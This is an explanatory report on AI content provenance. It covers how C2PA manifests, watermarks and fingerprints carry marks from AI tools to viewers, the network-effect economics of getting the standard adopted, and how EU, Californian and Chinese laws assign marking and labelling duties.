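# Can regulatory mandates make an AI content provenance standard reach critical mass?

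## How a provenance mark gets from an AI tool to a viewer

Provenance is the origin of a picture, recording or text and the history of changes to it. An AI content provenance standard is a shared technical format for recording this information, so that one company's software can read what another company's tool wrote. The main standard grew out of work on certifying genuine news reports and video. It was later also used to mark AI-generated content, once AI tools began to produce faces, voices and street scenes that viewers struggle to tell from real ones. Several governments now require AI companies to mark what their tools produce. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for two of the largest such laws, in the European Union and California.

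A mark is a machine-readable signal in or attached to the content. A label is a visible or audible notice that someone made or altered the content with AI. A mark does nothing for a viewer until software turns it into a label, and that process involves several companies.

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded high street. She saves it, crops it and posts it on a social network, where a stranger sees it on his phone. Whether he learns that the flood never happened depends on what each step did to the file.

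### The provider signs the file

The provider, the company that offers the AI system, acts before the woman sees anything. OpenAI's servers generate the picture and write signed metadata into the file. This metadata describes the file's origin and carries a cryptographic signature that lets software detect later changes. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led body of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals under the Linux Foundation. C2PA's format is royalty-free and appears to users under the name Content Credentials.

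C2PA calls the block a manifest, which consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, and every standard manifest needs at least two. One records actions. For the flood picture, the action is "created", and a source-type field is set to the value for media from a trained algorithm, following C2PA's guidance for implementers on AI output. The other required assertion is a hard binding, which is a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one pixel changes. The claim ties the assertions together. Software then signs the claim with a private key that the signer keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

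The signer here is OpenAI, not the woman, and the record need not name her. A certification authority issues a certificate that connects OpenAI's key to OpenAI, and C2PA keeps a public Trust List of the authorities whose certificates it recognises. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a banking site belongs to the bank. C2PA also runs a conformance programme, which checks that products write and read manifests properly and meet security requirements.

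OpenAI's *Content provenance*, which documents the company's checking service, includes a sample result for one image. It lists the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image", and the generation time to the second. The service reports the manifest as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. OpenAI warns developers not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from these results.

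A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the assertions are true or that the picture shows something real. C2PA acknowledges these limits in its explainer, which describes the checks as covering whether provenance information is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list.

How reliable the assertions are depends a good deal on where they were signed. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, distinguish signing in data centres from signing on ordinary computers. In a data centre, professional administrators guard both the signing program and the key. The owner of a personal computer usually has administrator rights, and so can alter the signing program or get it to sign a false statement. Certificates under the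 conformance programme therefore record a security level. The flood picture comes from a data centre, so its record is about as reliable as these records get.

Katz, who leads policy at a company that builds provenance infrastructure, has a different worry about the trust list, which is that the large firms that make the signing tools also set the conformance rules and decide which signers are trustworthy. Katz would like libraries, archives and museums to act as independent custodians. The objection has some force, because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and Google and OpenAI sit on its steering committee. Much of the technical literature on the standard therefore comes from companies with a stake in it.

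### Saving, editing and uploading

The woman downloads the picture with its manifest intact and crops it in an editing program. If the program supports C2PA, it writes a second manifest, signed by the program's maker. The new manifest records that someone opened an existing picture and cropped it, and it lists the original as an "ingredient". The file also keeps the original's manifest, so a later reader can follow the history back to OpenAI.

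Many programs do not support C2PA. If someone crops a picture in one of them, the program may drop the metadata when it saves, or keep a manifest whose hash no longer matches the picture. Taking a screenshot instead of downloading the picture creates a new file with no manifest. People routinely crop pictures and take screenshots, so a provenance mark can be lost or invalidated without a deliberate attack.

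Then she uploads the picture to a social network, which makes its own copies in several sizes and levels of compression. Signed metadata most often disappears at this step. According to C2PA's guidance, older platforms "routinely" remove or corrupt it. A platform could keep the manifest and add its own to declare the resizing, but its engineers have to build that feature.

### Watermarks survive more and carry less

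OpenAI gave this fragility as its reason for adding a second kind of mark. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that ChatGPT images would carry SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark, alongside the C2PA manifest. Audio followed in July.

An encoder adds this kind of watermark by changing the pixels in a pattern too faint to see, and a matching detector looks for the pattern later. Because the watermark is in the pixels, it remains when the metadata is stripped, and it can survive a screenshot. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the image system, sets robustness to everyday use as a design requirement. So when the stranger's phone loads the resized flood picture, the watermark is probably still there, even though the manifest has probably been lost.

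A watermark has room for little more than a flag or an identification number, while a manifest can hold a whole editing history. Detection is also probabilistic, so a detector will sometimes miss a watermark and sometimes report one that is not there. Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, lists very simple or abstract pictures and very small edits as cases where a usable watermark may be missing. OpenAI also lists heavy compression, cropping and short audio clips.

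Watermarks are also vulnerable to deliberate attack. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated actors to be able to remove even the best current watermarks. Someone who works out the algorithm can also forge a watermark, which would make a genuine photograph look like AI output. Secrecy makes both attacks harder, but the public can't check watermarks without a detector, and attackers can practise on any open detector. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone.

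A watermark detector is different from an "AI detector", which has no key and guesses from a picture's appearance whether a machine made it. Young and colleagues speculate that AI detectors are about 95% accurate or better when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research that found off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70% on hard test sets. These limits explain why lawmakers and companies put effort into marks. But a mark exists only if a toolmaker chose or had to add it, so a watermark detector can't identify images from tools that add none.

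### Fingerprints and logs stay with the provider

Both methods so far put something in the file, but a provider can also keep its own record. When OpenAI's servers finish the flood picture, they could compute a fingerprint, a compact summary of how the picture looks, and store it. When somebody later submits a copy, software computes the copy's fingerprint and searches the stored fingerprints for similar ones. A good fingerprint barely changes when a platform resizes the picture. Platforms already find known child abuse images and copyrighted videos this way.

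A fingerprint is stored in a database, not in the file, so it can't be stripped from the file. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so a person should check any match that matters. Somebody has to pay for the database and protect it, and a searcher can find a match only with access to the database that holds the original. Young and colleagues judge fingerprints useful for manual investigation in high-risk cases but unsuited to giving the public automatic answers.

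A log, which C2PA calls a manifest repository, is the provider's stored copy of the manifests. If a platform has removed the manifest from a file, the identification number in the watermark leads to the log entry, which contains the full record. If the watermark is gone too, a fingerprint can be used to search the log instead. C2PA has specified a common way to query these logs but doesn't run a central one. Each operator decides what to store and who can access it.

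Young and colleagues examined what a checker might find when a provider uses a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They listed 60 combinations of results that could follow various attacks and errors. Only 20 justified high confidence, and in all of them either the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

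The second situation mostly doesn't help with the flood picture. If a platform deletes the manifest but changes nothing else, the picture still matches the hash in the log. If the platform also resizes the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the watermark shows only that the picture probably descends from something OpenAI generated, not what has changed since. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least separate weaker ones clearly. That protects viewers from wrong labels, but it would also leave many ordinary reposts of AI pictures unlabeled, because platforms routinely resize pictures.

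### The platform decides what the viewer sees

If a mark survives the upload, the platform still has to detect it, interpret it and display a label, in separate steps. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted one image, made with Microsoft Designer and carrying Content Credentials, to five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared in the examples after the uploader had opted in to one. One image is too few to estimate how often platforms label marked content, and platforms change their systems often, but an accurate mark did not guarantee an automatic label in this test.

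An accurate label can also mislead. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to erase a litter bin from a real photograph of a flood. The tool correctly signs the result as AI-modified, but if a platform shortens this to "AI", it implies that the flood is fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which parts of the picture were edited, with a thumbnail of the original. This requires a manifest, because a watermark alone cannot hold that much detail.

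Viewers can also check files themselves. OpenAI has a public web page for testing files, and Richardson and Kohli (2026) announced in May that Google was expanding its tools for understanding how content across the web was created and edited. According to IT Brief New Zealand, people had used the checking feature in Google's Gemini app 50 million times, while Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. The two figures measure different things, but manual checks are evidently rare relative to the volume of marked material. Most viewers will see a label only if the platform displays one.

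### Signing photographs at capture

The C2PA format used to mark AI output also lets cameras sign photographs as they take them. Google's Pixel 10 phone does this, as do some models from Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon. The photograph's manifest records that a camera captured the scene, and the camera's maker or the app's developer vouches for the signature.

Google (2025) explained the choice by citing research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI pictures wrongly come to believe that unlabeled pictures are real. Google therefore prefers to sort media by whether it comes with verifiable proof of how it was made.

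A viewer would want both kinds of mark because they fail in different cases. Marks on AI output exist only when the tool's maker adds them, and a forger can choose a tool that adds none. Signing a photograph at capture doesn't depend on the forger's cooperation, so a news agency can show that its flood picture came from a camera at a certain time even if fakes are circulating. But capture signing does nothing for the billions of existing photographs, or for a witness whose phone does not support it. Katz noted in August 2026 that Apple had not committed to C2PA. For these unsigned pictures, a mark on a competing AI fake may be the only provenance evidence available.

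Capture signing also has weaknesses. Katz describes pointing a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake, which produces a validly signed photograph of the fake. Sony's cameras counter this by recording depth information, which reveals a flat surface. Privacy is a harder problem. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that the metadata can include precise locations and details about creators, that only some of it can be redacted, and that products could override the standard's privacy guidance. On the Pixel 10, Google gives every photograph its own key and certificate so that nobody can link two pictures by comparing keys, but C2PA does not require other makers to do the same.

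### Coverage

Coverage is the share of AI-generated content that reaches viewers with a correct label. Along the route from tool to phone it is a product of four shares:

**coverage = marks applied × marks that survive × marks read by the platform × labels shown**

Each share is a fraction of the items that passed the previous stage. "Marks that survive" is the fraction of marked items that still have a readable mark after editing and upload, and "labels shown" is the fraction of marks that are read and lead to a correct label on screen. Labels that uploaders add by hand are additional, since they need no mark.

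In a hypothetical example where each of the four steps between an AI tool and a viewer works 80% of the time, providers would mark 800 of 1,000 AI-generated pictures. Of those, 640 would keep their marks, platforms would read the marks on 512, and viewers would see labels on about 410, or 41% of the original 1,000.

If one link were perfect and the others stayed at 80%, coverage would rise only to 51%. Reaching 80% coverage would take about 95% at every link. If platforms showed labels for only a tenth of the marks they read and the other links stayed at 80%, coverage would be about 5%. A law that got every provider to mark everything would raise that to about 6%.

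No single company controls all four shares. Providers apply the marks. Whether the marks survive depends on editing software, platforms and what users do with their files, and platforms alone decide whether to read marks and show labels. Providers and platforms each have a reason to wait, since a mark does little if platforms discard it, and a platform gains little from building a reader while few files carry marks. Voluntary adoption may overcome this if it reaches critical mass, the level above which more adoption follows without outside pressure. If it does not, legislators would have to act, and the question is whether law can raise all four shares together.

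## Why adoption has a threshold and when a law can push past it

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless to the only person who owns one. Provenance marks also have a network effect, so AI providers and social networks each have a reason to wait for the other to adopt them. A product like this can stay unused even when everyone would be better off using it. Whether a law can fix that, and how long it must stay in force, depends on who benefits.

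### Critical mass in a telephone network

The first detailed account came from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and its main example was the launch of a video-calling service. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, asked which groups of subscribers would be stable at a given price, meaning that every member wants to stay and nobody outside wants to join. Usually several groups of very different sizes are stable. One is the empty group, since a lone subscriber has nobody to call.

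Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, works through the simplest version. Each person has a number *w*, the amount he or she would pay if the whole population subscribed. If only a fraction *f* subscribes, the service is worth *w* × *f* to that person, who joins if this at least covers the price *p*. Suppose *w* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the fraction of people who want to subscribe, given that *f* already do, is

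**f\* = 1 − p/f**

Adoption settles where f\* equals *f*. Apart from zero, that happens at f = (1 ± √(1 − 4p))/2.

At a price of 0.16, the two solutions are 20% and 80%. If 25% of people subscribe at first, 36% will want to once they see this, then 56%, then 71%, and adoption climbs towards 80%. If only 15% subscribe, even the keenest person values the service at 0.15, less than the price, and everyone leaves. So 20% is the critical mass. Adoption could stay at exactly 20%, but a change of one subscriber would start it rising towards 80% or falling to zero.

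A higher price raises the critical mass, and above a price of 0.25 no critical mass exists. Just above 0.25, roughly three-quarters of the population would pay if everybody subscribed. The other quarter would leave, making the service less valuable to the rest. Some of them would then leave, and so on until nobody remained.

Rohlfs considered two ways to get past the critical mass: temporary free service for a chosen group, and a low introductory price that rises later. Either might involve "ruinous (albeit temporary)" promotional costs. Neither a seller nor a regulator has any guarantee that a higher stable level of adoption exists.

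A network can start more easily in small groups. Most people call a few friends and relatives, so a circle of friends can be enough to keep its members subscribed to a phone network. Schmalensee notes that Facebook's launch, one university at a time, fits this pattern. For provenance, the closest equivalent is a company that owns both the tool that creates content and the platform that displays it. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, the only platform that automatically labelled Young and colleagues' test image, and the design tool that made the image.

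### Why companies wait for each other

In Rohlfs's model, subscribers look only at who has already joined. Companies also try to predict who will join later. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models rival firms whose customers guess how large each network will become. In this model, the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes. If customers expect a firm to dominate, they pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

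Katz and Shapiro also asked whether rival firms would choose to make their products work together. In their model, a move to industry-wide compatibility that raises the firms' joint profits always benefits society, as long as its costs are one-off. But firms may reject a move that would benefit society. Suppose a shared standard costs an industry 10, raises the firms' total profits by 8 before that cost, and benefits customers by a further 6. The total benefit of 14 exceeds the cost, but the firms would lose 2, so they wouldn't adopt the standard. A firm deciding alone is even less likely to choose what is best for society, because it also ignores what its rivals would gain.

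They found that large firms with strong reputations tend to resist compatibility because it lets smaller rivals share the benefit of a big network. C2PA does not fit this prediction well, since Google and OpenAI sit on its steering committee. This is likely because few people choose an image generator based on how many other tools use the same marks, so a large provider loses little by sharing a format. The point about customers applies more easily, since most of the people who benefit from a mark on an AI picture are strangers who see it later and pay the provider nothing.

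In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) show that an industry can get stuck with an old standard when a better one is available, which they call excess inertia. This can happen when firms are unsure about each other, but not when they want the same thing and know everything about each other.

A small example shows how uncertainty can prevent adoption. Two firms would each gain 4 if both switched to a new standard, but a firm that switched alone would lose 6. If each knows the other's figures, the first can switch safely because the second is sure to follow. But if the first thinks there is only an even chance that the second will follow, it would lose 1 on average by switching, so it doesn't. It needs to be at least 60% sure of the second firm before switching. The second firm may reason the same way, so neither switches, even though both would gain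 if they did.

Firms can talk to each other, through a consortium such as C2PA, to reduce their doubt about whether rivals will switch. A law can reduce that doubt further because each firm then knows that its rivals have to switch.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied gradual transitions in which many people already use the old technology. Early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, which discourages anyone from going first. They also found that an industry can switch too readily and strand users of the old technology, a problem called excess momentum. A mandate that hurries everyone onto one format could do the same.

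### Providers on one side, social networks on the other

A provenance standard needs two different groups, the AI providers that write the marks and the social networks that read them, whereas every telephone subscriber both makes and receives calls. Economists call a business that brings two groups together a two-sided platform. A card network, for example, connects shops and shoppers. In *Failure to Launch*, Evans and Schmalensee (2010) concluded, assuming little about how customers behave, that such a business must get enough members of both groups on board to launch successfully. A law that reached only providers would therefore not solve the problem of getting enough social networks to read the marks.

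In some of these markets, customers can join several networks at once, a possibility that *Chicken & Egg* (Caillaud and Jullien, 2003) includes in its model of competing online intermediaries. AI providers can similarly use more than one kind of mark. OpenAI puts both signed metadata and a watermark in ChatGPT's images, which lowers the risk of choosing the wrong one, but someone still has to build the tools that read them.

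ten Kate and Niels (2024), in *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms*, worked out when two groups can pull each other upwards. They measure the pull of one group on the other as the percentage by which the second grows when the first grows by 1%. Critical mass requires the product of the two pulls to exceed 1.

Suppose 10% more marked content led social networks to do 15% more reading, and this led providers to mark 12% more. The two pulls are 1.5 and 0.8, and their product is 1.2, so each round of growth is larger than the last. If the extra reading led to only 6% more marking, the product would be 0.6 and each round would be smaller than the last. If one of the pulls is negative, there is no critical mass. An example from ten Kate and Niels is media funded by advertising, where a larger audience attracts advertisers but more advertisements put the audience off.

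Wider watermarking clearly gives people more reason to use detectors, because a larger share of the texts a detector flags will actually be watermarked. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, give the arithmetic for a detector that finds 90% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If one document in a thousand carries the watermark, a scan of a million documents produces about 900 correct flags and 999 false ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong. If one in ten carried it, the same detector would produce 90,000 correct flags and 900 false ones, and 99% of the flags would be right.

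It is doubtful that wider reading of marks in turn encourages providers to write them. When social networks read more marks, they label more of the posts made by a provider's customers. Some customers will welcome the labels or won't care, and others will look for a tool whose output isn't labeled. If the second reaction is stronger, reading discourages marking, and no level of adoption will sustain itself.

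### A worked example with 100 firms

A simplified industry of 100 equal-sized AI providers makes it possible to follow a law's effect step by step. Marking is worth 10x to each firm that does it, where x is the share of firms that mark. A firm marks if this value is at least as high as its cost of marking. Marking costs nothing for ten firms, 3 for fifty, 5 for twenty-five, and 12 for fifteen.

Without a law, the ten firms that can mark at no cost start marking. That brings x to 10%, so marking is worth 1 to each firm. Adoption stops there because marking would cost the next cheapest firms 3. But if 85 firms marked, marking would be worth 8.5 to each and cost each at most 5.

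If a law requires twenty of the firms with a cost of 3 to mark their content, adoption rises to 30% and marking becomes worth 3. The other thirty firms with that cost now break even, so they join voluntarily, and adoption reaches 60%. Marking is then worth 6, so the twenty-five firms with a cost of 5 also join, bringing adoption to 85%. The last fifteen firms never join because marking would cost them 12 and be worth at most 10.

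Once the twenty firms bound by the law and the fifty-five that followed have adopted the standard, the legislature can repeal the law and no firm will leave. Even the firms it compelled now get a benefit of 8.5 for a cost of 3.

The law would have failed if it had bound one firm fewer. With nineteen firms bound, adoption would have stopped at 29%, where marking is worth 2.9. No other firm would have followed, and the nineteen would have dropped out after a repeal. A regulator who did not know the firms' costs would see that the law had failed but not that it was one firm short. In a real industry, a few large providers count for far more than the rest, so which firms the law binds matters as well as how many.

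A regulator can also lower the threshold to the current level of adoption. Ten Kate and Niels describe start-up subsidies this way. If free marking software cut the cost for the fifty low-cost firms from 3 to 1, the original 10% would be enough for them to adopt, and the cost-5 firms would follow as before. Weber (2014) modelled such subsidies for internet services and said they aim to "reach the knee", the point from which the network effect raises adoption from almost nobody to almost everybody.

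Some evidence comes from SINPE, a payment app that Costa Rica's central bank developed. Alvarez and colleagues used its transaction records and found sizeable gains to each user from other people's adoption. In their model, people hold back until others have joined, and the best subsidy leads to universal adoption. The important condition, though, is that the users of a payment app get most of the benefit themselves.

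### When a law can be temporary

The example so far is a coordination problem. Each of the 85 firms would be better off marking if the others did, and the only obstacle is that it can't be sure they will. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, saw a possible role for government in such cases, because one outcome is better for everyone than any other.

Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, explains a kind of insurance that Dybvig and Spatt proposed. In the example of 100 firms, the government would promise to make up the difference if marking was worth less than 8.5. Every firm with a cost of 3 or 5 could then mark without worrying about what the others did. All 85 would do so, which would make marking worth 8.5, so the government would pay nothing.

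This works only if the government knows how costs are distributed. Park studied the harder case in which each firm's cost is private. In that case, the government could charge every adopter a fee and divide a fixed prize among them, so that each adopter gets more when fewer firms adopt. The scheme sometimes loses money, but it can reach the best voluntary outcome while breaking even on average.

A mandate serves the same purpose as the insurance, but works by assuring each firm that others will mark their content. It can lapse once they do.

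Dybvig and Spatt identified a second problem that insurance does not solve for free. Even the best voluntary outcome falls short of what would be best for the group as a whole, because each adopter ignores the benefit it brings to the others. If the last fifteen firms in the example joined, each would lose 2, or 30 in total. The other 85 would each gain 1.5, or 127.5 in total, because the value of marking would rise from 8.5 to 10. The gain exceeds the loss, but the fifteen would leave unless someone paid or compelled them to stay.

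### When a law has to be permanent

If each act of marking still produces a benefit of 10x but viewers get nine-tenths of it, the firm gets only x. When the law again binds twenty of the cost-3 firms, adoption rises to 30%, but marking is worth only 0.3 to each firm, so no other firms follow.

To reach 85%, the law must bind all seventy-five firms that have a cost of 3 or 5. It is still a good law, since each of these firms produces a benefit of 8.5 at a cost of at most 5. But each firm keeps only 0.85 of that 8.5, which is less than its cost, so all seventy-five leave when enforcement stops and adoption falls back to 10%.

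Most real cases fall between these two. The table shows what happens in the same industry as the firm's own share of the benefit shrinks.

| Value of marking to the firm itself | Adoption at which the cost-3 firms join by choice | Adoption after repeal of a law that had reached 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 30% | 85% |
| 6x | 50% | 85% |
| 5x | 60% | 60% |
| 4x | 75% | 10% |
| x | never | 10% |

With these invented costs, a temporary law has a lasting effect only if firms keep at least about half of the benefit. The exact cutoff depends on the costs, but there is one whenever marking costs anything. When firms keep a smaller share, the critical mass is also higher (middle column), so the law has to bind more firms before others follow.

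A temporary law looks better once one-off costs are taken into account. Engineers have to build the marking system only once, so after a repeal a firm compares its gain with the running cost alone. In the last row of the table, if nine-tenths of every firm's cost were one-off, the running costs would be 0.3 and 0.5, the gain would be 0.85, and all 85 firms would keep marking. If only half were one-off, all but the ten firms with no costs would stop.

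Schmalensee notes that Rohlfs studied a service that people could give up at any time, while much of the later research on network effects deals with long-lasting choices, such as buying a video recorder. Marking has features of both, because the software lasts but a provider can switch it off.

### What a provider gains and loses by marking

Which case provenance resembles depends on how much of the benefit the provider keeps and whether that share grows as others adopt the standard.

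The clearest private gain is reputation. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that companies can win credit by announcing a watermark, often without publishing technical details or letting outsiders check it. This gain does not depend on other companies marking their content, and if anything it shrinks as more of them do, because each company stands out less.

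A provider that already marks everything can also meet a new country's rules at little extra cost, but this gain depends on laws, so it can't replace them. A provider can also use a watermark for its own purposes, such as checking whether somebody has trained a rival model on its output, which Phan and colleagues mention. For that, the provider needs only its own watermark and detector.

None of these gains is a network effect. They explain why some firms mark early, like the ten firms with no cost in the example, but not why others would follow.

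The burden of adoption is partly technical. Phan and colleagues reviewed text watermarks and found that some methods add little computation per word, while others generate several candidate sentences and choose among them, which slows the service. Watermarking can also reduce the quality of the text. A provider that changes its secret keys must keep the old ones to check old content. Signed metadata for pictures avoids several of these problems, and C2PA charges no royalties.

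Detectors also add costs. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company that restricts its detector to keep attackers away has to manage keys and decide who gets access. The company then pays for a service that mainly helps others.

Losing customers is the cost that matters most in choosing between a temporary and a permanent law. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the first company to mark its output risks losing users to rivals that don't.

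OpenAI's treatment of text suggests that the concern is real. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company held back an earlier text watermark, and the one it introduced in 2026 operates only in the EU or for customers who opt in. A firm that expected marking to pay for itself would have little reason to limit it this way. OpenAI may also have had technical reasons, since a mark that disappears when someone paraphrases a paragraph has little benefit. When Nemecek and colleagues tested small samples after ordinary edits, detectors found the marks in 1 of 20 text and audio items, compared with 19 of 20 images and videos.

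Voluntary adoption looks more promising for images. Google and OpenAI were both watermarking images before the European and Californian requirements took effect, but they already knew the laws were coming, so this is weak evidence of what they would do without the laws.

### What changes when a law binds every rival

A mandate arguably costs firms less than voluntary marking would. If customers leave a firm because a rival offers unmarked output, a law that binds all rivals removes that alternative. Each firm still pays for the engineering, but it no longer loses those customers. A company might therefore support a law that requires marking, even if it would not mark its output alone.

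The argument depends heavily on all firms marking their output. Suppose each of the 100 firms has 1,000 customers who strongly prefer unmarked output and can switch freely. If ten firms mark, the other ninety share all 100,000 customers and get about 1,100 each. If 85 firms mark, the remaining fifteen get nearly 6,700 each. If all 100 mark, the customers have no unmarked option to switch to, and each firm keeps its own 1,000.

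The reward for not marking therefore grows as adoption rises, the opposite of a network effect, and disappears only when the law covers every provider. This also makes a repeal dangerous, because the first firm to drop its marks could attract all 100,000 customers. The assumption that these customers move freely is extreme, and most people may never notice a mark. But a law that binds most providers and leaves out a few will enrich those few, and full coverage is hard to achieve because anyone can run an open-weight model without the marking step.

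On this evidence, marking AI output looks mainly like the case in which the benefit is external, because viewers and social networks get most of it. The provider's own gains don't grow much as adoption rises, while its temptation to drop the marks may grow, so a law requiring them would probably have to stay in force. There is also a coordination problem, since marks are more useful to everyone when software can read them, but solving it would not make marking worthwhile for a provider whose customers dislike labels.

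Signing photographs at capture is closer to the other case. A news agency wants people to believe its pictures, so it gets much of the benefit of signing them, and that benefit grows as more social networks display the result. A temporary push might be enough there.

It is harder to predict whether social networks would keep reading marks after a temporary law ended. Building a reader is largely a one-off cost, which favours keeping it, and accurate labels might please users and advertisers. But labels might also make posts less popular, and that drawback would last for as long as the network showed them.

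Regulators could test these judgments by watching firms that a law does not bind. If the law is solving a coordination problem, those firms should start marking their content too. If the benefit of marking goes to others, adoption should stop where the law's requirements stop, as it did for OpenAI's text watermark.

A permanent law also has to look permanent to the firms it binds. Nemecek and colleagues count regulatory uncertainty among the reasons companies hesitate to invest. They cite the US Executive Order 14110 on AI, which called for tools to trace the origin of content and which the next administration rescinded in 2025. A provider that expects a repeal has reason to build the cheapest system that complies and to make it easy to switch off.

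## Which links in the chain the laws bind

To bring a provenance standard to critical mass, a law that makes providers mark AI content probably has to be permanent, cover all competing providers and apply to platforms too. The European Union, California and China each have a law in force that requires providers to mark what their tools generate, but the laws differ on who has to act after that.

If a woman generates a picture of a flooded high street and posts it, the legal duties depend on the jurisdiction. In China, the provider must put a visible label on the picture and write its origin into the file, the woman must declare that it is AI-generated, and the platform must check the file and label the post. In California, she has no duty, but from 1 January 2027 a large platform must read the provider's mark and show users where the picture came from. In the EU, the provider must mark the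 picture, but she is exempt as a private person and no rule requires the platform to read the mark. Someone in Lisbon could therefore see the fake flood with no label even though everyone involved had obeyed the law.

| Link | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Mark audio, images, video and text. From 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. No size threshold | Mark images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool. From 2 August 2026. Threshold of 1 million monthly users until 30 September 2026, none since | Add visible labels and metadata. From 1 September 2025. No size threshold |
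| Deployer | Label deepfakes and some texts on public matters. From 2 August 2026 | No separate duty, but licensees must keep the marking working | Same duties as a user when it posts |
| Platform | No fixed duty. Labelling is one possible measure for platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Read marks, show origin, keep marks in place. From 1 January 2027. Over 2 million monthly users | Check metadata, label posts, add its own metadata. From 1 September 2025. No size threshold |
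| App store or model-hosting site | No duty | Hosting sites must not knowingly offer systems that don't mark. From 1 January 2027 | App stores must ask whether an app generates AI content and check its labelling. From 1 September 2025 |
| Camera | No duty | Mark by default. Models first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 | No duty |
| User | Exempt for purely personal use | No duty | Declare AI content when posting, and leave labels alone |
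| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation | Set by other laws |

### The EU binds providers and professional users

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to give their output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, the technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the user's input, are exempt.

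Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including companies with no office there (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 50 of the AI Act applied from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were already on the market. Many of the big image generators were released before August, so unmarked pictures from them in the autumn were not necessarily a breach. The law firm Cobalt (2026) notes that material in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

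The European Commission's guidelines set out whom Article 50 covers, and national authorities will use them when they assess companies. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, only thirteen days before the duties began. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted.

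Article 50(4) covers labels and binds the deployer, a business or public body that uses an AI system in its work. Deployers have to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They also have to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. For evidently artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

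A town council that posted the flood picture as news would therefore have to label it. The woman wouldn't, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. This spares hundreds of millions of people a duty that nobody could enforce. But it means that ordinary users, who upload much of what appears on social networks, don't have to label their personal posts. Someone who earns part of their living from a video channel is harder to classify, but probably counts as a deployer for that work.

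Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For large companies the limit is the higher of the two, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. Regulation 2026/1744 gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The office can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties. National authorities supervise most other systems.

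### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, is meant to turn requirements such as "robust" and "interoperable" into something engineers can build. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting and more than 187 participants took part. Signing is voluntary, and providers and deployers can sign separate sections.

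A provider that signs commits to two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark. Suppose metadata survives 30% of uploads, a watermark survives 80%, and the failures are independent. Both would be lost in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of uploads, so at least one would survive in 86%. That is only six percentage points more than with a watermark alone, but metadata carries much more information when it survives.

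The provider must also offer a free way for anyone to check whether a file came from its system. It must retain marks already in the material a user feeds in. If the woman takes her flood picture to a second AI tool to add rain, the second tool must not remove the first one's mark. By 2 February 2027, six months after Article 50 began to apply, signatories have to make detection interoperable, so that someone with a suspicious picture should not need to try each company's checker.

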